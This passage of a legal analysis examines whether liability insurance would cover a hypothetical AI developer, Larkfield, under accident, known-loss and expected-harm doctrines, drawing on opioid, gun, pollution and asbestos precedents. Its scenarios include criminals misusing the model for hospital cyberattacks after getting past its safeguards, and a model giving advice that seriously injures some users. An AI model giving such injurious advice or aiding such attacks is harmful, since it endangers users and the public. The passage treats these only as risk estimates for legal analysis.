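*James River Insurance Co. v. SureFire* (2025) is the closest of the three to the misuse of an AI model, because the injuries came from a crime. Victims of a 2022 school shooting in Washington, DC, sued SureFire, which makes gun accessories. They called the shooting "foreseeable and entirely preventable" and accused SureFire of aiming its marketing at young men with a tendency to violence, according to Simpson Thacher's *California Court Rules That Liability Insurer Has No Duty to Defend* (2025). The insurer first agreed to defend SureFire under a reservation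 of rights. A federal judge then ruled that it had no duty to, because the victims complained of deliberate marketing, not a mistake such as a typing error in an advertisement. The judge did not treat the gunman's decision to shoot as an independent event, because the victims alleged that the shooting depended on the advertising.

Courts outside California have reached similar results. A federal court in New York ruled that two insurers did not have to defend or indemnify a Missouri retailer sued for selling "ghost gun" kits, which buyers assemble into guns that are hard to trace. The court found that the plaintiffs had not alleged harm caused by an accident, according to Law360's *Insurers Needn't Cover Retailer In 'Ghost Gun' Sale Suit*.

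Lawyers who represent policyholders dislike this line of decisions. Cléa Liquard of the firm Covington & Burling called the reading of the complaints in SureFire "misguided and very cramped", according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Wins in Opioid Cases Loom Over Gun, Climate Liability*. Covington also represents Meta against its insurers, so Liquard is not neutral. Other critics, in Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, fear that the Meta decision weakens the duty to defend, the broadest promise in the policy. Their concern is reasonable, because businesses do most things on purpose. If the act test limited coverage to slips such as typing errors and dropped chainsaws, it would exclude much of the carelessness that companies buy insurance for.

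California's trial courts have to follow Actavis, a published ruling by one of the state's own appeal courts, but California judges are free to disagree with McKesson, SureFire and Meta, which federal or Delaware judges decided under California law. Bloomberg Law's *Gun Company Appeals Ruling for Insurer in School Shooting Case* reports that SureFire appealed to the Ninth Circuit in August 2025. The appeal was still open when Rennie ruled in February 2026, and no decision appears to have followed. It matters to AI developers because the Ninth Circuit may say when a criminal's own choice counts as an independent event.

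### Whether a criminal user is an independent event

The best precedent for a developer is *Liberty Surplus Insurance Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Co.* (2018). A 13-year-old student sued a construction company working at her school, alleging that it had carelessly hired and supervised an employee who sexually abused her. The company had hired him on purpose, but the California Supreme Court held that the abuse could still be an accident from the company's point of view. That court is the final authority on California law, so its decision outranks everything Rennie relied on.

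Meta cited Ledesma and argued that independent third parties had created the harmful posts. Rennie thought the opioid and gun cases were more similar, because Meta had built its platforms to deliver other people's posts to users.

A developer can distinguish those cases more easily than Meta could. The opioid companies made money when people took more pills, and Meta made money when people spent more time on its platforms. Larkfield earns next to nothing from an attack on a hospital and pays staff to prevent one. Giving someone access to a model is also rather like hiring them, because both are deliberate acts that are nearly always harmless, though occasionally the person turns out to be a criminal. An employer controls its employees far more closely than a developer controls its users, so a user's crime looks more independent than an employee's.

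The requirement that harm be "unforeseen" is harder for a developer to meet. Larkfield's Finding A, that its model can attack computer networks, came with an estimate of how often people would try to use it for such attacks. What Larkfield foresaw depends on which stage of that estimate is considered.

| What might happen | Expected number a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
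| Someone makes a serious attempt to use the model for a major attack | 20 | Almost 100% |
| An attempt gets past the safeguards | 1 | 63% |
| An attacker breaks into an important target | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| An attack causes a loss above $500 million | 0.005 | 0.5% |

(The last column assumes that the events are independent of each other.)

An insurer will argue that the "happening" was misuse of the model, which Larkfield was almost certain would occur. Larkfield will argue that it was the break-in at the hospital, which its staff expected about once in twenty years. Larkfield has the better argument, because the second step is to identify what produced the damage, and the safeguards should stop 19 out of 20 serious attempts before anyone is hurt. A 5% chance is also far from the "functionally inevitable" results in McKesson. But the contractor in *Navigators* lost because it had known of a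 risk, without anyone having to show that the damage was inevitable. A California court could decide Finding A either way.

Finding B, that about 30 of Larkfield's 300 million users will suffer serious injuries each year, looks worse for the company in California. No criminal's act comes between the model's advice and the injury, and an insurer could fairly call 30 injuries a year inevitable. Larkfield would have to argue that dangerous advice is a defect, like the doors in *Geddes*. A supplier that doesn't know its doors are faulty can make that argument more easily than a developer that has estimated how many users its product will injure.

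The comparison with Ledesma could fail entirely if a developer had been warned about a particular user. The student in that case accused the company of failing to discover what sort of man it had hired, whereas the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse OpenAI's leaders of knowing about a dangerous user and choosing to tell nobody. An insurer would argue that such a complaint describes a deliberate act followed by the event the staff had feared.

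Skipping the tests would not have helped Larkfield at the first step, since even a developer that knows nothing about its model releases it on purpose. The tests matter at the second step, where their records can help or weaken Larkfield's case depending on whether they show that harm was improbable or that injuries were expected.

### Knowledge of a risk in Hawaii and Virginia

The Hawaii Supreme Court applied the injury test in *Aloha Petroleum v. National Union Fire Insurance Co.* (2024). Honolulu and Maui had sued Aloha and other fuel companies over the effects of climate change. According to the law firm Robinson Cole, they alleged that the oil companies had known in the 1960s that their products would change the climate, and had been at least reckless in selling them. Aloha asked two AIG insurers to defend it under policies they had sold to its parent company, according to a case summary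 by the legal publisher Justia. A federal court then asked the Hawaii Supreme Court whether reckless conduct could be an accident under state law.

The court said that reckless conduct could be an accident, because a reckless person knowingly takes a risk but does not know that harm will follow. Its example was a taxi driver who runs a red light while texting. Everyone would call the crash an accident, even though the driver knew that texting was dangerous. In Hawaii, conduct is accidental unless the insured intended the harm or was practically certain that it would happen. It did not matter that Aloha had sold fuel deliberately, or that the plaintiffs traced the industry's knowledge of the danger back some sixty years.

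Aloha still lost its cover because the court also held that greenhouse gases are "pollutants", so the policies' pollution exclusion applied to damage from emissions (Simpson Thacher, *Coverage Litigation*, 2025). Similarly, a court could find that harm caused by an AI developer was an accident but deny cover under an AI exclusion.

Virginia's highest court had considered similar allegations in *AES Corp. v. Steadfast Insurance Co.* (2012) and ruled for the insurer. The Alaskan village of Kivalina, which was losing the sea ice that protected its coast, had sued AES and other energy companies over the cost of moving. The villagers alleged that AES deliberately emitted greenhouse gases and knew, or should have known, that global warming would result. The court accepted that a deliberate act can have accidental results, but held that damage is not an accident if the lawsuit describes it as a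 natural and probable consequence of the act. Because the villagers had described the damage that way, it made no difference whether AES itself had expected it.

Courts that look at the injury can still disagree about whose expectations count. In Hawaii, the insured's own state of mind decides whether the harm was an accident, while in Virginia a company can lose coverage because the plaintiffs allege that anyone would have expected the harm. A Virginia policyholder's coverage therefore depends on the wording of the complaint nearly as much as Meta's did.

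In Hawaii, Larkfield should win the accident question on Finding A, because even a 5% chance of a serious break-in is far below practical certainty. A jury might call the release reckless, but recklessness would not take the harm outside the cover. In Virginia, the same estimate suggests that an attack was possible but not probable. But the victims' lawyers will want to allege that it was probable, and at the defence stage the court will start from their allegations.

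Finding B is a hard case in both states. Larkfield was practically certain that somebody would get hurt, yet any one user had only a one-in-ten-million chance of serious injury in a year. An insurer will argue that the risk should be measured across all 300 million users, and Larkfield will argue that it should be measured only for the person who is suing. They would have the same dispute under the expected-or-intended exclusion.

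### Fighting the insurer and the victims at once

An insurer that disputes cover often wants to prove, as the victims do, that the insured knew what it was doing. Meta called this a "two-front war" and complained that its insurers had in effect joined forces with the families. If Larkfield's insurer obtained the release memo and questioned the executives about it, the victims' lawyers would try to get the memo and the testimony too. The judge in the insurance case might also make findings about what Larkfield knew that the company could not reopen in front of the victims' jury.

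Larkfield would also be in an awkward position. It would want to show the jury that it had taken every reasonable precaution, and to show in the insurance case that the victims had accused it of ordinary carelessness. Lawyers can honestly argue both, because one is about the facts and the other is about the accusation, but Meta's experience shows how easily the two get mixed up. Its counsel told Rennie that Meta had created an app which, the plaintiffs allege, caused addiction through Meta's negligence. Rennie cited the remark as confirmation that creating the app was intentional.

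When the two cases share disputed facts, California requires the pause that Meta asked for, and the insured does not have to show that it would otherwise suffer harm. Lawyers call this a Montrose stay, after a 1993 decision involving the Montrose Chemical Corporation.

Meta's insurers got around this by asking only about the duty to defend, which Rennie could decide from the complaints without settling any shared facts. Rennie added that a pause would be unfair to the insurers, who might have to keep paying for a defence they did not owe.

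An insurer that argues only that Larkfield released its model on purpose can probably get a quick ruling, so the pause is least useful against that argument, which is the one that hurt Meta most. An insurer that wants to rely on Findings A and B has to prove what Larkfield's executives read and believed, and California courts often pause disputes that depend on the insured's state of mind. Detailed records of what Larkfield knew would therefore tend to slow the insurer down, at least in California.

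Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court in June 2026 to overturn the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). The article puts the possible cost of such lawsuits to social media companies at up to $400 billion. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If Meta wins, Chubb will lose its claim to recover the defence costs it has already paid. The Delaware judges could also ask the California Supreme Court what "accident" means in a case like this, and its answer would do more to settle the law than another out-of-state court's prediction of California law.

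Google has done better so far by choosing where to litigate. A Travelers company sued it in Delaware in November 2025 over whether its insurance covers claims that YouTube addicted children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hit With Travelers Suit Over YouTube Addiction Claims* (2025). AIG also sued Google there, but Google had sued AIG in California 16 days earlier. In September 2026 the Delaware court paused AIG's case in favour of Google's, according to Santiago's *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California* (2026). Meta had waited about two months after Hartford sued to file its own case, and Rennie held that this was too late to count as suing at the same time. Google's win takes the AIG dispute away from the judge who ruled against Meta, according to Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*. If California law governs Google's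 policies, though, the California judge will still have to follow Actavis, and Google will have to explain why designing YouTube is different from marketing opioids.

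## Applying the rule against insuring a known loss

The known-loss rule bars insurance for a loss that the buyer already knew about, so a developer can lose cover even for an accidental injury. Larkfield had recorded all three of its findings by the end of December 2026, and its policies began on January 1, 2027. Whether this timing matters depends on what counts as the "loss", which could be the danger itself, a person's injury, or the company's legal liability for that injury. Companies usually learn of a danger long before anyone holds them liable for it, so they have much more time to buy insurance if the loss is the liability.

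### The pesticide maker and the acid pits

Montrose Chemical made the pesticide DDT in Torrance, California, until 1982. Between 1968 and 1972, it paid a hauler to take its waste to the Stringfellow acid pits, a disposal site that the state had designed and licensed. By 1970, toxic waste was seeping from the site. On August 31, 1982, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notified Montrose that it considered the company a "potentially responsible party", which meant Montrose might have to help pay for the clean-up. The first of Montrose's four liability policies from Admiral Insurance took effect six weeks later, on October 13.

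The federal and state governments sued Montrose, and so did a large group of people who blamed the site for illness, property damage and 27 deaths. Admiral refused to pay for Montrose's defence. The trial judge sided with Admiral because Montrose had known before October that it was likely to be liable. The California Supreme Court ruled for Montrose in *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Admiral Ins. Co.* (1995).

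The court started with two sections of California's Insurance Code. Section 22 defines insurance as a promise to cover loss or liability arising from a "contingent or unknown event", and section 250 allows insurance against any such event, "whether past or future". Because the legislature wrote "or", an event that the insured knows about is still insurable if it is contingent, meaning that it might not happen.

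The court then held that, in liability insurance, the rule bars coverage only for a known *liability*. A lawsuit over the acid pits may have been inevitable by August 1982, but Montrose could still have won it. Admiral's policies also covered only injury and damage that happened while they were in force, and in October 1982 nobody knew whether any would occur or how much. The court concluded that a company can insure against a claim as long as no legal obligation to pay has been established.

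Justice Baxter agreed that Montrose should win but thought this reasoning went too far. Taken literally, it would let a driver who had run over a pedestrian buy insurance at any time before the verdict. Baxter read the statute to mean that the injury, not just the court's judgment, must be uncertain or unknown. Montrose still won on that reading because new injuries kept occurring, and each was uncertain until it occurred.

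Larkfield could insure against future users' injuries under either approach, but only the majority's reasoning would let it insure against a claim over an injury it already knew about. Some courts in other states have adopted the majority's reasoning, but others refuse cover well before anyone has established liability, so a developer would be safer planning around Baxter's version.

Admiral lost only on the duty to defend. The court left open whether Montrose had expected the damage and whether it had wrongly kept the EPA's letter from Admiral. Montrose first told Admiral of the allegations in February 1985, and Admiral then renewed the policy. The court also said that insurers can seldom use the known-loss rule to avoid paying for a defence, because the parties usually dispute what the insured knew. The rule is therefore less of a threat to policyholders early in a case than the argument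 that defeated Meta, which the judge could decide from the complaints alone.

### How insurers rewrote the policy

ISO responded in a circular dated January 7, 1999, which cited the Montrose decision in explaining why it was changing the policy, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Montrose Endorsement* (2020). The change, called the known-injury condition, became a mandatory addition to the form later that year and part of the main text in 2001. Under this condition, the deciding question is whether the insured knew of *injury or damage*, even if no one had yet established liability.

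Under the condition, a listed person knows of an injury as soon as that person reports it to any insurer, receives a demand for compensation, or becomes aware of it "by any other means". A demand is enough even if the company thinks the claim is false. IRMI points out that the listed people could include an administrative assistant whose job is to receive claims. A chatbot is not an employee, so if a user tells Larkfield's model that its advice put them in hospital, Larkfield can argue that it did not know of the injury until a listed person read the conversation.

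If a listed person knows of an injury before the policy begins, the new policy also excludes any "continuation, change or resumption" of it. On this point the condition is stricter than Baxter's rule, which would have allowed insurance for further harm from a known injury. The insured may still have cover, because the insurer whose policy was in force when the injury occurred remains responsible for its later effects.

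Suppose one of the two injured users in Larkfield's Finding C damaged their kidneys in October 2026 by following the model's advice and needs a transplant in 2027. The risk manager knew of the injury in November, so the 2027 policy won't pay for the transplant. Larkfield would have to claim under whatever policy it held in October 2026.

The outcome is less obvious if the same kind of advice injures a *different* person in 2027. An example from IRMI supports the insurer. A contractor learns on July 1 that tanks it built are leaking chemicals, and it renews its insurance on August 1. In October the factory owner finds that the chemical has spread, and in November a neighbour complains of a contaminated well. IRMI treats both as continuations of property damage that the contractor already knew about, so the new policy covers neither, even though the neighbour had not complained before. But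 if other neighbours fall ill from drinking the water, nothing in the condition clearly excludes their claims, because the contractor knew only about property damage, not bodily injury.

*Allianz Global Risks US Insurance Company v. Technicolor USA, Inc.* (2025), an Indiana Court of Appeals decision, helps Larkfield more. In 2004, about 600 former workers at a factory in Taiwan sued companies in the Technicolor group, alleging that chemicals there had made them ill. The group later bought policies from Allianz that began on January 1, 2014. In 2016, another 1,147 former workers sued over the same factory. Allianz argued that Technicolor had in effect bought insurance for a loss that had already happened. The court disagreed because the new plaintiffs were different people who had not sued when the policies began.

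Allianz's argument under the known-injury condition also failed. Hirschten (2025), in *Client Update*, explains that the insurer could not identify anyone in the second group whose injury Technicolor had known about before 2014. It had shown only that Technicolor knew there were probably other victims. The court also put the burden of proof on the insurer, answering a question for Indiana that is still open in many other states. Hirschten's firm represented Technicolor, but other lawyers describe the outcome the same way.

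The two examples can be reconciled if courts ask whether the harm physically spread. Contamination that seeps from a factory into a neighbour's well is arguably the same damage getting bigger. One user's kidney failure doesn't spread to another user, so Finding C should not bar cover for people injured in 2027. A computer worm does spread, which makes it closer to the leaking tank. If a criminal used Larkfield's model to write a worm that ruined equipment at one hospital in December 2026, and Larkfield's risk manager heard of it that month, an insurer could fairly treat equipment ruined at other hospitals in January as a continuation of the December damage.

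### How likely the loss has to be

Courts also apply an unwritten known-loss rule, mainly in cases about older policies that lack the known-injury condition. Some courts give the written condition priority over this rule, as the Indiana Court of Appeals did in *Indiana Insurance Company v. Patricia Kopetsky*, where it held that the policy's wording about known claims controlled. States that apply the unwritten rule disagree about how sure the insured must have been of the loss.

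Illinois has one of the broadest versions of the rule. In *Outboard Marine Corp. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance* (1992), the Illinois Supreme Court barred cover if the insured "knows or has reason to know" of a substantial probability of loss. Outboard Marine had discharged industrial chemicals called PCBs that reached Waukegan Harbor and Lake Michigan. In February 1976 the EPA issued an order describing the discharge as "an imminent and substantial danger" to people living nearby, and a new insurer's policy began in March. The order gave the company reason to know of a probable loss, so the new insurer owed neither a defence nor payment. The court sent the dispute over earlier policies back for a decision on the facts, because knowing that it was releasing waste did not by itself mean that the company knew it would probably be liable.

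Courts in California and Illinois reached opposite results on policies that began only weeks after the company heard from the EPA. The courts' rules differ, but so do the documents the companies received. The EPA's letter informed Montrose that it might be responsible, while its order informed Outboard Marine that the company's own discharge was endangering people. For an AI developer, a regulator's request for information would be closer to Montrose's letter, and an order to withdraw a model because it was injuring people would be closer to Outboard Marine's order.

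Indiana requires more certainty than Illinois. In *General Housewares Corp. v. National Surety Corp.* (2000), a cookware maker had agreed with state regulators to clean up polluted sites before it bought the policies in dispute. The Indiana Court of Appeals objected to the Illinois wording because a loss that is only probable is still a risk, and insurers can charge more for it. The court held that the rule bars coverage only if the insured had *actual* knowledge that a loss had occurred, was occurring or was "substantially certain" to occur, by which it meant virtually inevitable. An insured cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding that knowledge.

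General Housewares, a cookware maker, argued that it had not known how much the clean-ups would cost. The court rejected this argument, replying that a driver who negligently hits a pedestrian is substantially certain to be liable, even if nobody can estimate the amount for months. The company still won the appeal because its insurer might have known of the loss too. The known-loss rule does not apply when both sides know of the loss, and the company had apparently given the insurer a securities filing that mentioned its environmental problems. An AI developer could likewise argue that its insurer knew of the loss if it had sent the insurer the system card. That argument would not help with the known-injury condition, which makes no exception for injuries that the insurer also knew about.

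The Pennsylvania Supreme Court came close to the Illinois position in *Rohm & Haas Co. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (2001). The chemical company Rohm and Haas bought a laboratory business in 1964 and soon discovered that its site contained large amounts of arsenic. It told state officials, its insurance broker and its primary insurer, but there was no evidence that its excess insurers ever learned of the contamination. In 1980 Congress made owners and former owners of polluted sites liable for cleanup, and in 1988 the company asked its excess insurers to cover more than $21 million in costs. The lead opinion denied coverage because the company knew or should have known that it would probably face losses big enough to reach its excess policies.

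That opinion carries less weight than it seems to. According to FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Issues Two Important Insurance Coverage Opinions*, the insurers won four to three, but one of the four justices agreed only that the company had committed fraud by withholding information and did not endorse the known-loss test.

Justice Castille, dissenting in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, argued that people buy liability insurance because they can see a risk, and pointed out that the law creating the liability did not exist when Rohm and Haas bought its policies. Indiana's appeal court accepted a similar argument in an earlier dispute over the Taiwanese factory. It held that the owner could not have known of a clean-up liability that Taiwan's legislature created only in 2000, according to PSRB's *Known Loss Means Known Loss* (2015). The argument may matter to AI developers because legislatures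 are still writing the rules on AI liability. If a state made developers liable in 2028 for injuries from models released earlier, a developer would have a good argument in Indiana that it had not known of that liability when it bought its 2027 policy.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, sets out a rule on known liabilities in its Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance (2019), which courts may follow but do not have to. Under this rule, a liability is known only if the policyholder actually knows, before the policy begins, that a judgment large enough to reach that policy is substantially certain unless the case settles. Even then, the policy covers the liability if the policyholder disclosed it when applying or renewing, unless the policy's terms provide otherwise.

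| Source | Is it enough that the insured should have known? | What the insured has to know before cover is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Known-injury condition in the standard form | No | The injury has already happened, at least in part |
| California Supreme Court, 1995 | No | A legal obligation to pay already exists |
| Indiana Court of Appeals, 2000 | No, unless it deliberately looked away | Liability has arisen or is virtually inevitable |
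| Restatement, 2019 | No | A judgment large enough to reach the policy is substantially certain, and the insurer has not been told |
| Illinois Supreme Court, 1992 | Yes | There is a substantial probability of loss or liability |
| Pennsylvania Supreme Court, 2001 (lead opinion) | Yes | Losses large enough to reach the policy are likely |

### A known disease and an unknown number of victims

The asbestos cases are a useful comparison for a developer that already has victims and expects more. National Gypsum made building products containing asbestos for more than 50 years. According to VanHofwegen, about 100,000 people and the owners of several thousand buildings eventually brought claims against it. In *Stonewall Insurance Company v. Asbestos Claims Management Corporation*, its insurers argued that it had expected such claims when it bought some of its policies, since it knew that asbestos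 caused disease and people were already suing.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, rejected that argument in *Stonewall Ins. Co. v. Asbestos Claims Mgmt. Corp.* (1995). National Gypsum knew about the disease and about many claims, but it did not know how many people would be injured, how many would claim, or how much it would ultimately have to pay. The court considered that uncertainty enough to make the remaining losses insurable.

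Not knowing the amount made no difference in General Housewares, but there the cookware maker had a fixed number of polluted sites and had already agreed to clean them up, so only the cost was uncertain. National Gypsum did not know how many more people would become ill or which of them would win their claims. Larkfield's position is much more like National Gypsum's.

### Applying the rules to Findings A and B

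Finding A, the 0.5% yearly chance of a major attack on a hospital, should not be a known loss anywhere. A one-in-200 chance is neither substantial nor likely, as Illinois and Pennsylvania require, and it is far from inevitable. Courts have refused to apply the rule even where the insured allegedly knew that something was badly wrong. The National Law Review describes a dispute over an explosion in which an insurer argued that the owners had kept running facilities they knew, or should have known, were "susceptible to catastrophic failure". The judge threw out that part of the insurer's case.

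The quality of the estimate matters more in Illinois and Pennsylvania, where courts also consider what the insured had reason to know. Suppose Larkfield's staff wrote down an estimate of 0.5% but ignored test results showing that most attackers could get past the safeguards. A court in either state could judge the company by what it should have learned from those results. In Indiana, Larkfield would be protected if it made an honest mistake, but not if it decided not to read the results.

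Finding B is harder, because Larkfield expects about 30 serious injuries a year. These injuries haven't happened yet, so the written known-injury condition doesn't apply. Under the unwritten rule, the insurer has to show that Larkfield's liability was likely in some states, and certain in others. If one in ten injured users sues and wins or settles, and each claim costs $1 million, Larkfield should expect to pay about three claims a year, with about a 95% chance of paying at least one.

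An insurer in Illinois would argue that a 95% probability is substantial. In Indiana, it would quote the remark in General Housewares that the question is more when an event will occur than whether it will. This conflicts with Knutsen and Stempel's view that a loss can be insurable even if only its timing is uncertain.

Larkfield's best answer, as on the accident question, is that a court should measure the risk to the individual claimant. Technicolor supports this, because the Indiana court refused to treat knowledge of one group's claims as knowledge of another's. Adding the claims together would also have the strange result that a supermarket chain that knows some customers will slip on its floors every year could not insure against those claims, though a single shop could. Larkfield should win this argument, though Illinois courts do not appear to have decided it for injuries spread across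 millions of customers.

If a court did add the claims together, the lead opinion in Pennsylvania and the Restatement would still require it to look at each layer of insurance. Suppose Larkfield's primary insurer pays the first $5 million of the year's claims. With three claims expected at $1 million each, there is only about an 8% chance that the year's total would exceed $5 million. Larkfield might then lose its primary cover for these claims, but it would not have known that a loss to the excess policies, which provide most of its $300 million of cover, was likely.

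The insurer's argument also relies on the figure of 30 a year, which comes from only two injuries. If the true figure is 4, the chance that Larkfield pays at least one claim falls to about a third, while at 108 at least one payment is practically certain. This uncertainty helps Larkfield, just as not knowing the number of victims helped National Gypsum.

### What changes at each renewal

Each annual renewal is a new policy, so anything Larkfield learns in 2027 is prior knowledge for the policy that begins on January 1, 2028.

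Some of the rule's effects are harmless. Suppose 30 users are injured during 2027 and Larkfield's risk manager hears of them all by December. The 2028 policy won't cover those injuries, even if they get worse, but the 2027 policy should. Larkfield has a problem if the 2027 policy has reached its limit or contains an AI exclusion that the 2028 policy lacks, because it can't use the 2028 policy to pay for the older injuries.

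The uncertainty that makes future injuries insurable has also shrunk by renewal. When Larkfield bought its 2027 policies, the plausible range was about 4 to 108 injuries a year. After a full year with 300 million users and 30 injuries, it is about 20 to 43. If one injured user in ten still receives compensation, the chance of at least one payment in 2028 is now between 86% and 99%. Larkfield still cannot say who will be hurt, but an insurer in Illinois would have a stronger case than it had a year earlier.

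Insurers will therefore find it easier to contest the later policies of a developer that keeps careful count of injuries, at least in states that require actual knowledge. Failing to keep count protects a developer less in Illinois and Pennsylvania, where a court can ask what the records should have shown.

Letters and lawsuits that arrive during the year matter in the same way. In August 2026, for example, 15 state attorneys general sent a letter to OpenAI. In California, a letter like that would not make any resulting liability known, because it does not establish a duty to pay. In Illinois, an insurer could argue that the letter gave the company reason to know that a claim was probable, and an official finding that the company had caused the damage would make that argument much stronger. A lawsuit already filed by an injured person is a demand for compensation, so under the known-injury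 condition that person's injury is known from the day the claim reaches someone on the list.

Larkfield can reduce the danger by telling its insurer what it has learned before each renewal. In the Indiana case, the cookware maker's securities filing might have saved its cover, and under the Restatement, disclosure is normally enough. Disclosure also makes it harder for the insurer to rescind the policy later. But an insurer that learns of 30 injuries can raise its price, refuse to renew or add an exclusion. National Gypsum's insurers began explicitly excluding asbestos claims in 1985, ten years before the Second Circuit held that the company had not bought insurance for a known loss.

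## Applying the exclusion for expected or intended harm

Unlike the known-loss rule, the expected-or-intended exclusion depends on what Larkfield foresaw when it acted. For most claims, that act will be the worldwide release in January 2027. But Larkfield also chooses each day to keep the model available, so something it learns in June can affect cover for an injury in July, even if it bought the policy in good faith.

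Nobody is likely to argue that Larkfield intended to hurt its users, so the dispute will be about the word "expected". Courts disagree about how likely the injury must have been and whether it is enough that the insured *should* have expected it.

### What counts as expecting an injury

In February 1975, a sewage pump in Carter Lake, Iowa, overloaded and shut off, flooding William and Kesano Mecseji's basement with raw sewage. City staff restarted the pump but didn't fix the underlying problem. The pump failed the same way five more times that year, flooding the basement each time. The Mecsejis won $11,404 from the city, but its insurer, Aetna, would pay only for the first flood.

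The dispute led to the Eighth Circuit's *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna Casualty and Surety Company* (1979), still the leading case for a broad reading of "expected". Aetna argued that the city had expected the later floods because they were reasonably foreseeable. The court rejected that definition because a victim can win a negligence claim only if the harm was foreseeable, so Aetna would have collected premiums for liability cover and almost never had to pay. It held instead that an injury is expected if the insured "knew or should have known that there was a substantial probability" of it. The court added in a footnote that the warning signs must show that the harm is highly likely, not merely possible. The later floods met that standard, but Aetna still had to pay for the first four because it had run the city's defence for months before warning that it might refuse cover.

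California courts use a narrower test, from the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Shell Oil Co. v. Winterthur Swiss Ins. Co.* (1993). Shell made pesticides on land near Denver leased from the US Army, and both Shell's and the Army's waste contaminated the soil and groundwater. The federal government put the damage and clean-up costs at $1.8 billion. Shell had received warnings for decades. About 1,200 ducks died at the site's lakes in spring 1952, as Shell was taking over, and in 1970 the Army told Shell that the basin holding its waste was probably leaking. The basin kept receiving Shell's waste until 1978.

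The trial judge gave the jury a definition like the one in Carter Lake, and the jury denied Shell cover for all 31 policy years. The appeal court overturned the verdict, except for policies whose pollution exclusions barred cover anyway. It reasoned that a company that should have known damage was likely *should have expected* the damage, but may not have actually expected it. The right question was whether Shell "knew or believed its conduct was substantially certain or highly likely" to cause that kind of damage. The judges saw no real difference between "practically certain" and "highly likely". They disagreed with the Eighth Circuit mainly over whether the insured had to actually believe that damage was that likely.

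An insurer can meet the California test without the company admitting that it expected an injury. In reply to the objection that no company would ever admit this, the judges said that circumstantial evidence can prove what somebody knew, as it does in criminal trials. They added that a company would probably lose if it had avoided confirming its suspicions so that it could deny them later. The objection is even weaker for a frontier developer, because its staff write their estimates down. Larkfield's insurer, for example, could use the release memo as evidence.

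The Second Circuit's *City of Johnstown, New York v. Bankers Standard Insurance Company* (1989) is more generous to policyholders. The EPA warned in 1977 that sludge at the city's landfill was a potential hazard, and in 1978 state officials named the landfill as the most probable source of contamination in the groundwater. The city kept the landfill open, and its insurers argued that it must have expected the pollution. The court, applying New York law, held that an insured loses cover only if it intended the damage or knew that the damage would "flow directly and immediately from its intentional act". Taking a calculated risk after a warning was therefore not enough to lose cover.

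The judges relied on an earlier New York case about a contractor whose work had pushed rocks and water against a neighbour's garage. The damage that followed could still count as an accident, even though the neighbour had complained and pointed out cracks in the wall. The judges in Carter Lake had also said that the city in their case took a calculated risk, and held that it lost for that reason.

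The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court's *Aloha Petroleum, Ltd. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA* (2024) falls between the California and New York decisions. It relied on an earlier case in which a worker was electrocuted after drilling too close to power lines, and his family alleged that his employer had recklessly ignored safety standards. The employer kept its cover because, although the death may have been probable, nobody alleged that the employer was practically certain of it.

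| Court | Is it enough that the insured should have known? | How likely the injury had to be |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth Circuit, 1979 (Iowa law) | Yes | Substantially probable, meaning highly likely |
| California Court of Appeal, 1993 | No | Substantially certain or highly likely |
| Hawaiʻi Supreme Court, 2024 | No | Practically certain |
| Second Circuit, 1989 (New York law) | No | Sure to follow directly and immediately from the act |

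### Makers that knew their products could injure people

Shell and the two cities were accused of damaging particular places. Asbestos manufacturers are a closer comparison for an AI developer because they sold a product to many people and knew it made some of them ill.

Several of these manufacturers were in dispute with their insurers in *Armstrong World Industries, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1996), the California Court of Appeal asbestos ruling that Meta cited. By Meta's account of the ruling, general knowledge that a product could cause harm did not amount to expecting the harm.

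New York's highest court took a similar view in *Continental Casualty Co. v. Rapid-American Corp.* (1993). Rapid-American had inherited an asbestos manufacturer's liabilities, and plaintiffs alleged that the dangers had been known. The court still required the insurer to defend it, following Johnstown's reasoning about warnings and calculated risks. This gives that reasoning more weight, because the federal court in Johnstown could only predict how New York's own judges would decide. New York's lower courts have not been entirely consistent. Simpson Thacher lists a 1999 trial-court ruling, *Rapid-American Corp. v. Allstate Insurance Co.*, among the decisions in which courts asked what the insured should have known. The list also includes *Weber v. IMT Insurance Co.* (1990), in which Iowa's Supreme Court followed Carter Lake.

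These rulings help Larkfield, but they don't settle its case. Someone who worked with asbestos for years faced a far higher risk than the one in ten million that a chatbot user faces, so if those illnesses were unexpected, the user's injury should be too. But the evidence against asbestos companies was mostly letters and medical reports showing that they knew of a danger, while Larkfield's executives read a forecast of about 30 serious injuries a year. An insurer will say that this goes well beyond knowing of a danger in general.

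### A limit that California policies cannot remove

In California, a company would gain little by paying its insurer extra to delete the exclusion. Under section 533 of the state's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act", though the insured's negligence does not release the insurer from liability. The legislature has not changed this rule since 1873. Courts read it into every policy, and insurers cannot agree to cover losses it bars. They can still choose to cover less than it allows.

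In Shell, the California Court of Appeal decided which acts are wilful. Causing damage on purpose qualifies, as do wrongful acts that are always harmful, such as sexually abusing a child, whatever the abuser claims to have intended. The court added any deliberate act that creates liability and that the insured expected to cause damage, with "expected" meaning the same as in the policy. Reckless acts remain insurable, as in Hawaii.

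Losing the argument over "expected" would therefore be worse for a developer in California than for one elsewhere. A developer in Hawaii could look for a policy with different wording, but no wording would help in California.

In 2022 a California appeal court used the statute to deny cover to a food company that had inherited the liabilities of a paint maker. The paint maker had promoted lead paint for use inside homes with actual knowledge of the health hazard that would result. The court denied cover even though the paint maker could not have known which children would be poisoned. Larkfield's insurer would certainly cite the case. Larkfield's best reply is that lead paint was dangerous when people used it exactly as advertised, whereas Larkfield's model hurts one user in ten million, when it gives bad advice that Larkfield has tried to prevent.

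### Thirty likely injuries, each of them unlikely

Finding B raises the same dispute here as it did over accidents and known losses, because serious injuries are practically certain across all 300 million users, but the risk to the person suing was one in ten million.

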